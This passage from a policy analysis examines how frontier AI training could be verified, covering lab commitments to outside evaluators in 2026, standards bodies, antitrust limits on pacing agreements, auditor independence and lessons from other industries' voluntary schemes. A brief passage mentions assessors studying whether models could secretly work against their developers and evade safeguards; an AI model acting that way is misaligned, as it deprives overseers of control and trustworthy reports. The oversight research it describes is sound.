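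A lab could also ignore the trust and collect internet data itself, and Chan and colleagues consider a ban on scraping infeasible. The trust would therefore have to offer something better than scraping. Most web pages come without a licence, so their owners keep all rights by default. If a law let the trust license this material, a lab could train on it and keep a complete training record without fear of copyright suits.

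The price might deter labs. A 1% royalty on $10 billion of revenue would be $100 million, twenty times the overhead in the example. The trust would also lose bargaining power as models generated more of their own training data. As of 2023, Chan and colleagues knew of no effort to set up such a trust for training data.

### What could bring in the first lab

A scheme can start with inducements that one buyer, investor or government can offer to one lab, such as liability protection, a government contract, a loan condition or a data licence. Other inducements depend on having many members, so they can only help an existing scheme grow. An insurer needs records from several labs before it can tell whether verified labs make fewer claims, and customers learn to look for a label after they have seen it on several products. Trust between rivals also grows with membership.

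In the simplest version of the six-lab game, the first three labs to join would lose 8, 5 and 2 respectively if each considered only the labs that had already joined. Rewards slightly larger than those losses would bring them in. The fourth lab would then gain 1 without any reward, and the rest would follow. A temporary offer, such as a government grant for the first three labs to test the method, could be enough.

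If outsiders gained 2k from the restraint of k members, even the sixth lab would do better by staying out. The reward for joining would therefore have to go to all six labs and last as long as the scheme. A legal protection that members lose when they leave suits this case better than a one-off grant.

### What labs said and did in 2026

Support for outside checks grew quickly during the year. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block dangerous models (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). In September, he proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The commitment, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), covers "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Amodei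 called it the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable and said Anthropic would take it alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

The details were harder to agree on. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. CNA cites a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic later became more open in them.

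Anthropic can't veto METR's reports under the terms it announced on 15 October. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories the two agreed on beforehand, and METR can state publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. Clubic reports that METR protects secrets by keeping its embedded team separate, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material.

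Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can receive checkpoints, source code and training data when an evaluation needs them. A verifier would need much the same material to replay part of a run. But OpenAI has asked the assessors to do other work, such as examining whether its models could secretly work against their developers and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment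 and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. That study checks how the model behaves rather than how much compute the run used.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme but finds it falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

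Both labs have thus endorsed broad outside verification but adopted a narrower kind of audit. Neither arrangement is a proof of training, though both give outsiders access that could help develop one. Political pressure seems to be the main reason the labs adopted these audits. Both companies link their programmes to the accord they signed with the White House, and OpenAI's followed months of criticism over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

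## Who could set the standard, and may competing labs agree on it?

Labs and outside evaluators currently negotiate access one contract at a time. A shared standard needs an organisation to write it, replace tests that researchers break, and decide who may act as a verifier. That organisation needs people who understand frontier training, and most of them work for the labs it would check.

Competition law also limits what the labs may decide together. It usually lets them agree on how to measure training, but an agreement on how much to train could be an illegal cartel.

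### The candidates

The Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded, could start soonest because it has already published rules for counting compute. Its members know frontier training well, but they would be writing the rules for their own audits. The published rules exclude abandoned versions of a model and don't mention teacher models. Whatever the reasons, both choices reduce the compute its members would have to report.

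In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test the most powerful models before release. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, it would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would have to hire top engineers and pay for large-scale computing.

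FINRA is a private organisation, but its power comes from the law. Most US brokerage firms have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules. Without a similar law for AI, a lab could leave an oversight body if it disliked the body's findings.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a joint body with Anthropic and Google, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). Most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to the news site The Information. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays The Information's report without independent confirmation. The three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. They had first wanted federal oversight,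 but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's fuller account of the same report, lists the body's planned tasks: supporting outside testing before deployment, setting rules for reporting incidents, defining how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accrediting auditors. Proof of training is not on the list, though accredited auditors could check such proofs. The organisers had not settled who could join and did not expect the first evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models. A limit among the leading US labs would have to include Meta, so this body would need to expand before it could support one.

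The US government's testing centre, CAISI, already tests frontier models and does not depend on the labs for funding. But 李 reports that some people planning the new body doubt CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests. CAISI also answers to an administration that is competing with China, so Chinese labs would have little reason to trust its verdicts.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has the widest reach. Its members are national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China. But an ISO standard typically takes about three years to write, so a proof-of-training scheme could be broken before its standard is finished. Researchers broke the first proof of learning in about a year.

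The European bodies CEN and CENELEC can give a standard more legal force. If the European Commission accepts one of their standards under the AI Act, regulators presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal duty. These bodies are slow too, and missed the Commission's original April 2025 deadline for a first set of AI standards.

A government can also write the rules itself. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes Australia's plan, announced in November, to put standards for frontier AI into law. A new regulator would enforce them, with technical advice from the country's AI Safety Institute. Labs would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, but the announcement does not address transparency about training data.

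| Candidate | Expertise | Speed | Independence from labs | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | The labs' own engineers | As fast as its members agree | Low | None |
| Planned FINRA-style body | The same, plus its own testers if well funded | Launch possible by early 2027 | Low without government oversight | None without a new law |
| CAISI | Experience of testing, but limited resources | Depends on its budget and on politics | High | Voluntary |
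| ISO | Broad, with fewer frontier specialists | About three years | Moderate, as companies send experts | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| CEN and CENELEC | Similar to ISO | Years | Moderate, for the same reason | Can support compliance with EU law |

No candidate meets every criterion well, but they could divide the work. The labs' engineers could draft the counting rules and record formats, and a government institute could try to break the tests. ISO could adopt the parts that rarely need to change, such as how to count a multiplication. A body that moves faster than ISO could keep the list of approved tests and withdraw any that fail.

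### Measuring training and limiting it

Six labs that agree to count a multiplication and an addition as two operations can each still train a model of any size. But if they also agree that none of them will use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model before June, they are limiting what they offer customers, much as an oil cartel does when it sets production quotas.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat price fixing and bare limits on output as illegal "per se", without examining their actual effects on the market. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

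Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output, in which case a safety argument would probably not succeed as a defense. The labs would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together but each set its own timetable.

Safety might not count for much under the rule of reason either. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous construction. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of antitrust experts' views, one contributor says this ruling arguably prevents agencies from offsetting harm to competition with benefits of another kind.

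EU law makes a similar distinction. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally raises no problem if anyone can help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it, and access is on fair terms. The Commission applied this distinction in 2021 when it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. It did not object to them standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

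For proof of training, the US analyses suggest roughly this order of risk:

| What the labs agree | Likely risk under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| How to count operations and store records | Low, if the process is open and the standard voluntary |
| To let an outsider check each lab's own claims | Low, if the outsider keeps plans confidential |
| To tell one another about planned runs and release dates | Higher, because rivals could adjust their plans |
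| To get suppliers to refuse labs that have no certificate | High, because it could count as a boycott |
| To train no model above a certain size | Highest, because it could count as a limit on output |

This makes some solutions to the participation problem legally risky. A pledge to cap training once four labs have signed would help a lab that fears acting alone, but it is close to the agreement in the last row. A pledge to publish records in a common format once four have signed carries much less risk. A government can also make chip sales conditional on verification with less legal risk than a group of labs would face if they asked Nvidia to refuse to sell to their competitors.

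Even a measurement scheme could pass sensitive information between rivals. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* lists training investment, release timing and technical standards among the subjects that may raise competition concerns. The verifier should therefore keep any advance register of large training runs confidential and publish figures to everyone at once, after each run.

### Exemptions and safe harbours

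Amodei asked in September for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

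US competition officials have mostly opposed an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already allows some cooperation on safety, and offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance, according to Mondaq.

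Officials and experts have cited a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity as a precedent. In it, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. The statement helps labs that want to warn one another about a flaw in a test, but it does not settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development.

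Labs could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan. Most contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection preferred this kind of guidance to an exemption, and one thought a standard-setting organisation could work under current law. A proof-of-training standard suits this procedure well because the labs could submit the counting rules and record format.

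The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers what Holland & Knight calls partial protection. If a joint research venture notifies the government, the act guarantees that courts will judge it under the rule of reason and limits antitrust damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times the loss.

Congress extended these protections to standards organisations in 2004, but not to the companies that take part in them. To qualify, an organisation has to be open and balanced, with due process, appeals and decisions by consensus. A closed group of three labs would struggle to qualify.

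*Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, asks the agencies to restore a safe harbour for information sharing from their 1996 healthcare guidelines and build on it. The safe harbour covered surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, and there were at least five contributors, none with more than a quarter of the weight in the result. Labs could publish a combined compute figure under similar rules, though one very large lab could exceed the one-quarter limit. Certificates for individual labs would fall outside the safe harbour because they name the company.

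Agency guidance would not stop private lawsuits, though courts may find it persuasive. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a suit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The claim is unproven, but it gives a lab's lawyers a reason to be careful about joint meetings.

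Only legislation could give the labs firmer protection. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes an attempt to include a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. But Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that Washington had passed no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei argued that only a legal mandate could ensure that every company complied. A mandate would also avoid most of the antitrust problem, because labs that obey a limit set by Congress don't need to agree on one among themselves.

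### Rules that only incumbents can afford

Ferguson suspects that large labs want regulation because it keeps new competitors out. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, objected similarly to Amodei's November plan. Axios reports that he argued large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but companies making many small custom models cannot.

This objection is stronger when more of the cost is fixed. Suppose a scheme costs each lab $5 million a year for staff and software, plus 5% of what it spends on training. A lab that spends $1 billion a year on training would pay $55 million, or 5.5% of that budget, while a lab that spends $10 million would pay $5.5 million, or 55%.

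A minimum size would exclude most small models. A company that uses 10²¹ FLOP to adapt an existing model is at one ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold. But a rule that also counts the starting model's compute, so that labs can't avoid the minimum by splitting their runs, would cover this company if it had started from Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute exceeds the threshold. The standard could let the company cite the original model's certificate and document only its own changes, unless those exceeded a set size.

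Safety advocates object to ignoring small models altogether, because users can download some of them and remove their safeguards. That is a good reason to test such models for dangerous abilities, but a full record of every small training run would add little.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant US labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to a few large companies writing them. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Cohere has since signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, whose signatories agree to develop and follow common technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed it, but Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not.

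Incumbents can also shape rules around what they already do. The newsletter AI Central accuses the White House accord's signatories of this, arguing that the accord's controls match teams they already have. The planned standards body could do the same, since it would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

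The largest labs have most of the relevant knowledge and run most of the training that a standard would cover, so excluding them would produce a worse standard. It would be better to let them contribute without letting them decide alone, and some of FINRA's rules show how. Its board has more members from outside the industry than from within it, small firms elect as many board members as large ones do, and firms with more revenue generally pay higher fees.

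An AI standards body could have eleven votes, with three for large labs, three for smaller developers and five for outsiders, and require seven to adopt a rule. Neither the developers nor the outsiders could then adopt a rule alone. Any lab, including developers of open-weight models, should be able to join on the same terms.

The body should also publish its tests and provide free software for running them. Small labs could then prepare their records without hiring a specialist firm, and independent researchers could look for flaws in the tests. Publishing the tests would not help a lab cheat as long as it could not predict which segments would be checked.

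Large labs would still have some advantages under these rules. A large lab can send ten engineers to a drafting committee while a start-up sends one, and the committee may settle the important details before anyone votes. The body could use some of the large labs' fees to pay for independent experts to attend.

### Who pays the verifiers, and who can dismiss them?

A verifier that depends on a lab for income has a reason not to fail that lab. For example, a verifier that expects to keep a $5 million-a-year contract for five years could lose $25 million by issuing an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators without government oversight could start "rubber-stamping" results to keep their clients.

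Evaluators are funded in different ways. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its part in investigating the Hugging Face breach, and in August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. Anthropic pays directly for staff from Faculty, owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards, but says that in the long term the money should come from a shared fund or from governments.

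Paying verifiers from a shared fund would weaken the link between a verifier's income and its findings. Each lab could contribute according to the compute it used, and the standards body would assign it a verifier at random for a fixed term. The lab could object to a verifier with a conflict of interest, but it couldn't choose a replacement. This works only if the standards body is independent of the labs, since otherwise they could influence verifiers through it.

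The choice of advisers matters for the same reason. 李 reports that the organisers of the planned standards body had discussed METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser, though they had not yet approached everyone on their list. Barnes knows the work well, but a body that accredits auditors should not take her advice on whether to accredit METR, which she heads.

A lab can also weaken verification by discouraging its staff from talking. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reports that Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed.

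Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A standard could reduce such disputes by listing what staff may tell a verifier without permission, such as the existence of an undeclared training run, and by giving them a confidential way to report it. It could also require a lab to notify the standards body before ending a verifier's access. Without these rules, a lab could meet every technical requirement and still let its verifier hear only from approved employees.

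Governments could also license independent organisations to test whether labs meet safety criteria, as Fathom proposed in June 2025. A bipartisan bill in the US House, the FRONTIER Act, includes this idea, and California has enacted its own version. As in Ball's plan, a verifier that approved bad work could lose its licence. But a lab that still chose and paid its verifier could look for the most lenient one.

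There are also few people to do the work. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and placing six people in each of six labs would take 36 of them. Evaluators like METR have so far mainly tested models rather than checked training records. CNBC quotes Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania as saying the field is "not robust enough right now".

Better technical proofs would reduce the need to trust a verifier, since anyone with the public checking program could recheck a zero-knowledge proof. But a dishonest auditor could still warn the lab which training steps it would have to prove, so a public random number should determine those steps, as in *OVIG*.

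## What have voluntary verification schemes in other industries achieved?

Other industries have tried several of the arrangements AI labs are considering, from self-reporting with no outside check to audits by people the company neither chooses nor pays. Researchers have measured the results of some of these schemes. None of the schemes checked anything like a training run, so they are mainly useful as evidence of how companies behave under a given rule.

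### Self-reporting without penalties

The US chemical industry started the Responsible Care programme in 1989 to repair its reputation. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered for the conduct of careless ones. The industry's trade association made the programme a condition of membership.

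Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 practices but set no limits on emissions. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could have met the rule on reducing waste by using less office paper. Members graded their own progress each year and sent the results to the association. No outside party had to verify the results, and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

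King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the emissions that plants must report to the US government by each chemical's toxicity, and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with dirtier plants than their peers were more likely to be members. Before the programme began, members and non-members had been reducing emissions at about the same rate. Afterwards, non-members' yearly reduction rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2, according to the company-level estimates.

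That does not prove that the programme slowed its members' progress. In another comparison, members' slower progress was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than non-members did. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme did not speed up its members' progress.

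A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found worse results. It estimated that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. The estimate used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and a method meant to separate the programme's effect from the kind of company that joined. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference was equal to nearly four years of reductions.

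One explanation is that membership helped poor performers hide, since outsiders find it harder to tell which members deserve a badge when all of them can show it. A training standard that let labs file their own records unchecked would create the same opportunity, and would most benefit the labs with the most to hide.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because there are only a handful of frontier labs. Each is more visible than one chemical company among 1,500, and a large lab may care enough about the industry's reputation to do more than its share. But researchers found that Responsible Care had failed only because US plants had to publish their emissions. Labs publish nothing comparable about training, so a failing scheme could look successful for years.

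King and Lenox contrast the chemical programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US nuclear operators founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The institute twice shared its assessment of a member with the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book on the institute, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

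The threat of a shutdown probably helped, but we can't tell how much from a single case. The nuclear industry also had few operators, and government regulation limited competition between them. There are also few AI labs, but they compete fiercely, and no regulator can yet shut one down for a bad training record.

### What an outside audit adds

Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory from 2005, which provided a test of outside audits. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others in the industry before and after the change. Across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions.

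This result would surprise anyone who expects auditors to fix a weak scheme. King had argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, alongside pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. The audits may have had little effect because the original codes described procedures, and an auditor can confirm that a plant follows a procedure even if it pollutes as much as before.

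An auditor of AI training could make the same mistake by confirming that a lab keeps its logs in the right format without rerunning any of the training.

ISO's environmental standard, ISO 14001, has a better record. A certified site must review its environmental practices, assign responsibility for them and plan how to correct problems. A site may declare itself compliant, but ISO strongly encourages an outside audit, and certified sites must pass another every year. Setting up the system and having it audited cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per site.

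*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared 151 certified US sites with more than 3,500 uncertified ones, all subject to federal clean-air law. The average site was in violation for about 2.7 of the 24 months in 2000 and 2001 (11.4%). Certification was associated with about 1.8 fewer months in violation (7.7 percentage points). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about one week to three and a half months.

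Potoski and Prakash accounted for each site's earlier violations and tried to correct for the possibility that well-run sites were more likely to seek certification. The correction depends partly on the assumption that a site's emissions affected its later compliance only by making certification more or less likely. If that is wrong, some of the apparent benefit may come from the kind of site that joined. In their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, they also report that certified sites pollute less on average.

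The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the audits, because certified sites also adopted a new management system. Potoski and Prakash suspect that audits discourage deliberate violations while the management system prevents accidental ones, but they have no direct evidence for either.

Better record-keeping would help a lab that had forgotten to count a teacher model's compute, but it would do much less about a lab that was deliberately hiding a run, unless the auditor looked beyond the records the lab supplied.

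ISO 14001 also operated alongside government inspection. Inspectors decided whether a site was breaking the law, whether or not it was certified, and sites they had visited more often in 1995 and 1996 were more likely to become certified later. One state official called the standard the "gold standard" of its kind but said very few regulators would give certified sites an automatic pass. A proof-of-training scheme without a regulator would lack this pressure.

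About 25 US states gave legal protection to companies that promptly disclosed and corrected violations found in their own audits. The study found no detectable effect of this protection on whether sites sought certification, though with only 151 certified sites it could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that legal protection for training records would be enough to persuade labs to join.

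### Auditors whom companies neither choose nor pay

The best evidence on how to organise audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

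The researchers tested a different system for two years. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes, the sample had 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat; 233 used the new system and the rest kept the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

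Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and falsely reported far fewer plants as compliant. The audited plants then reduced their pollution. Duflo and colleagues ran a randomised trial, so they could attribute the improvement to the reforms with more confidence than the studies of Responsible Care or ISO 14001 allow.

But the treated plants got the reforms as a package, so the comparison can't show which part did the most. A training scheme that adopted the central fund and left out the repeat measurements could not count on the same result. Each part has a counterpart for training records, and each would be harder to arrange:

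| Reform in Gujarat | Counterpart for training | New difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | A standards body assigns a verifier to each lab | With only three qualified verifiers, a lab has a one-in-three chance of drawing the same one next time |
| Fixed fee from a central fund | All labs pay into a shared fund | A few labs would provide most of the money |
| Repeat measurements by someone else | A second verifier reruns the same segment | A second team needs access to the lab's secrets |
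| Bonus for accuracy | Higher pay when the two reruns agree | Honest reruns differ slightly because of hardware noise |

The auditors' habit of reporting figures just under the limit is also a useful warning sign. If hundreds of developers reported their training compute and many claimed between 9 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a regulator would have reason to suspect the figures. If only six labs reported, two figures just under the limit could easily be a coincidence.

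Gujarat's plants were also already subject to environmental regulation. The experiment shows that better incentives can make auditors more honest, but it doesn't show that a company free to refuse would accept an auditor it couldn't choose. Labs might find random assignment the hardest part to accept, because a verifier would see secrets far more valuable than a factory's emissions data.

### How browser makers made a public log nearly universal

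Certificate Transparency shows how a company that controls access can help a voluntary scheme. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate in which a company, called a certificate authority, vouches that the site belongs to the bank. Browsers trust many authorities, and any one can issue a certificate for almost any site. In 2011, intruders broke into a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and issued themselves false certificates, including one for Google that attackers used to spy on people in Iran.

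Google engineers responded by designing a public log to which authorities would submit every certificate they issued. The log uses a Merkle tree, like the training commitments described earlier, so its operator can't quietly remove or change an entry. It works in four steps:

1. The authority sends a new certificate to one or more logs.
2. Each log returns a signed, dated promise to publish it.
3. The website presents this promise along with its certificate, and the browser checks it.
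4. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

Certificate authorities had little commercial reason to take part at first, since their customers' certificates worked just as well without being logged. Google began to change that in 2015, when its Chrome browser started requiring logging for one premium type of certificate. That year, the logs helped expose an unauthorised certificate for Google's website, issued by a company owned by Symantec, then one of the largest authorities. Chrome extended the requirement to all new publicly trusted certificates from the end of April 2018, and Apple introduced a similar rule that October.

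After that, most visitors to a website with an unlogged certificate would see a warning. An authority that refused to log would therefore have lost its customers, whatever other authorities did. In the six-lab game, a lab that joined alone lost 8, but the browser makers had made joining worthwhile even for the first certificate authority.

No experiment compared the internet with and without this requirement, so the evidence is the order of events and the authorities' commercial reason to comply. Some authorities had logged their certificates voluntarily, but it is hard to see why the rest would have done so without pressure from browsers.

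The technology would transfer easily to training records, but two features that made the certificate log effective would be missing.

The first is a reader who knows what the records should contain. A bank can recognise a false certificate because it knows which ones it requested. Outsiders don't have a list of a lab's training runs, so they wouldn't notice a missing hash.

The second is a gatekeeper. Browsers could enforce complete logging by rejecting unlogged certificates when someone tried to use them. But a model trained in secret works as well as any other, so someone would have to refuse to run it or to supply the chips to train it. Cloud providers could do this for labs that rent their computers, and chip suppliers have some influence over all labs, but a lab that already has its own data centres could carry on for years without either.

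A gatekeeper can also have interests of its own. Google made the browser, ran some of the logs and issued certificates. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent out computing power and develop AI models, so a rule that one of them imposed on its customers could burden its competitors. If the three companies agreed on the rule, they would also face the antitrust problem of a joint refusal to deal.

Privacy would also be a bigger problem for AI labs. Certificate logs reveal the names of some websites before their owners announce them, which is usually a minor nuisance, but the dates of large training runs are commercially sensitive.

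### Who wrote the rules and who enforced them

Few industries have anything like a browser, and most of those with serious security risks have ended up relying on the government. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report for the research organisation RAND, reviewed seven US schemes that make companies protect sensitive sites or data. These examples show how the division of labour varied, and what went wrong:

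| What the rules protect | Who wrote them | Who enforces them | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card data | An industry council | The industry | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates |
| The electricity grid | An industry group, with federal approval | The industry group and a federal regulator | Some companies did not fully follow the earlier voluntary rules |
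| Health records | The federal government | The health department | Audits found widespread violations after years of self-assessment |
| Defence information held by contractors | The Defense Department | The Defense Department, through contracts | Audits in 2019 found that contractors did not consistently apply the required protections |
| High-risk chemical sites | The Department of Homeland Security | The same department, until its authority expired in 2023 | Its cybersecurity guidance went more than a decade without an update |

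The electricity grid is the closest parallel to labs that begin with a voluntary scheme and hope for a law later. After a power failure in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in the United States and Canada, the industry created a group to set voluntary reliability rules. The group eventually asked Congress for the power to enforce them, and Congress granted it in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. The voluntary period gave the law an organisation and a set of rules to build on, but it lasted almost four decades.

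For both health records and defence contracts, the government at first mostly accepted organisations' own statements that they were following the rules. When auditors examined a sample, they found that safeguards as basic as a second login step were missing. The Defense Department now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment before they can win a contract.

A training scheme would be easier to check than these programmes, because there are only a handful of frontier labs and a verifier could examine every one each year. The health rules cover more than a million organisations, and the department at one point had only 60 investigators, or one for every 17,000. Keeping the rules current would be difficult, because guidance on AI training could become outdated within a year. Even some chemical sites, which change slowly, found ten-year-old cybersecurity guidance irrelevant.

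The payment card industry shows that companies can sometimes enforce rules on one another without the government. Banks and card companies had a shared interest in doing so, because fraud at one careless shop hurts others in the network. AI labs have a similar interest in preventing accidents at rival labs, which could damage the whole industry's reputation. They lack this shared interest when the rules limit the pace of development, because a lab that breaks them may get ahead of the others.

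Mitch and colleagues compare several ways to apply these lessons to AI security. They rate the likelihood of compliance as high for government-enforced standards and medium-low for an industry certificate, because a lab that refused the certificate would risk little beyond its reputation. But industry certification would burden labs less and make better use of their expertise.

These ratings are judgements. Mitch and colleagues could not establish which existing scheme produced the best security, because little public data exists on how well the companies protect themselves. The schemes also cover security practices, which an inspector can examine at any time, whereas a training run leaves only the records the lab chose to keep.

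The review suggests that enforcement can be useful without being harsh. Most of the schemes reserve penalties for serious or repeated violations and first give a company time to fix the problem. This supports repeating a failed training check before penalising a lab.

### The labs' promises to the White House in 2023

AI companies have already tried a purely voluntary scheme. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more companies followed over the next year. The commitments included having outsiders test their models, protecting the weights of unreleased models and reporting publicly on their models' abilities and limits. The companies did not promise to prove how they had trained a model. The commitments carried no penalties, and no official body was responsible for checking them.

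Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke each commitment into specific actions and looked for public evidence that each company had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies received zero.

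The scoring counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. A company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it in detail, but outsiders could not distinguish such a company from one that had done nothing. Labs would face the same problem with training records because they also want to keep those secret. A promise to keep good records would be worth little unless someone outside the lab could inspect them.

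The public scores may still have been useful, since a company could see where it trailed its competitors and what evidence would raise its score. But nobody can tell how much the commitments themselves achieved, because there was no comparison group. Some companies would have tested their models anyway, and Executive Order 14110 made some reporting compulsory for part of the period.

The main change since then is that Anthropic and OpenAI gave independent evaluators access in autumn 2026. The labs that signed the later White House accord have also agreed to hire external auditors, but they will choose and pay them themselves, as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment.

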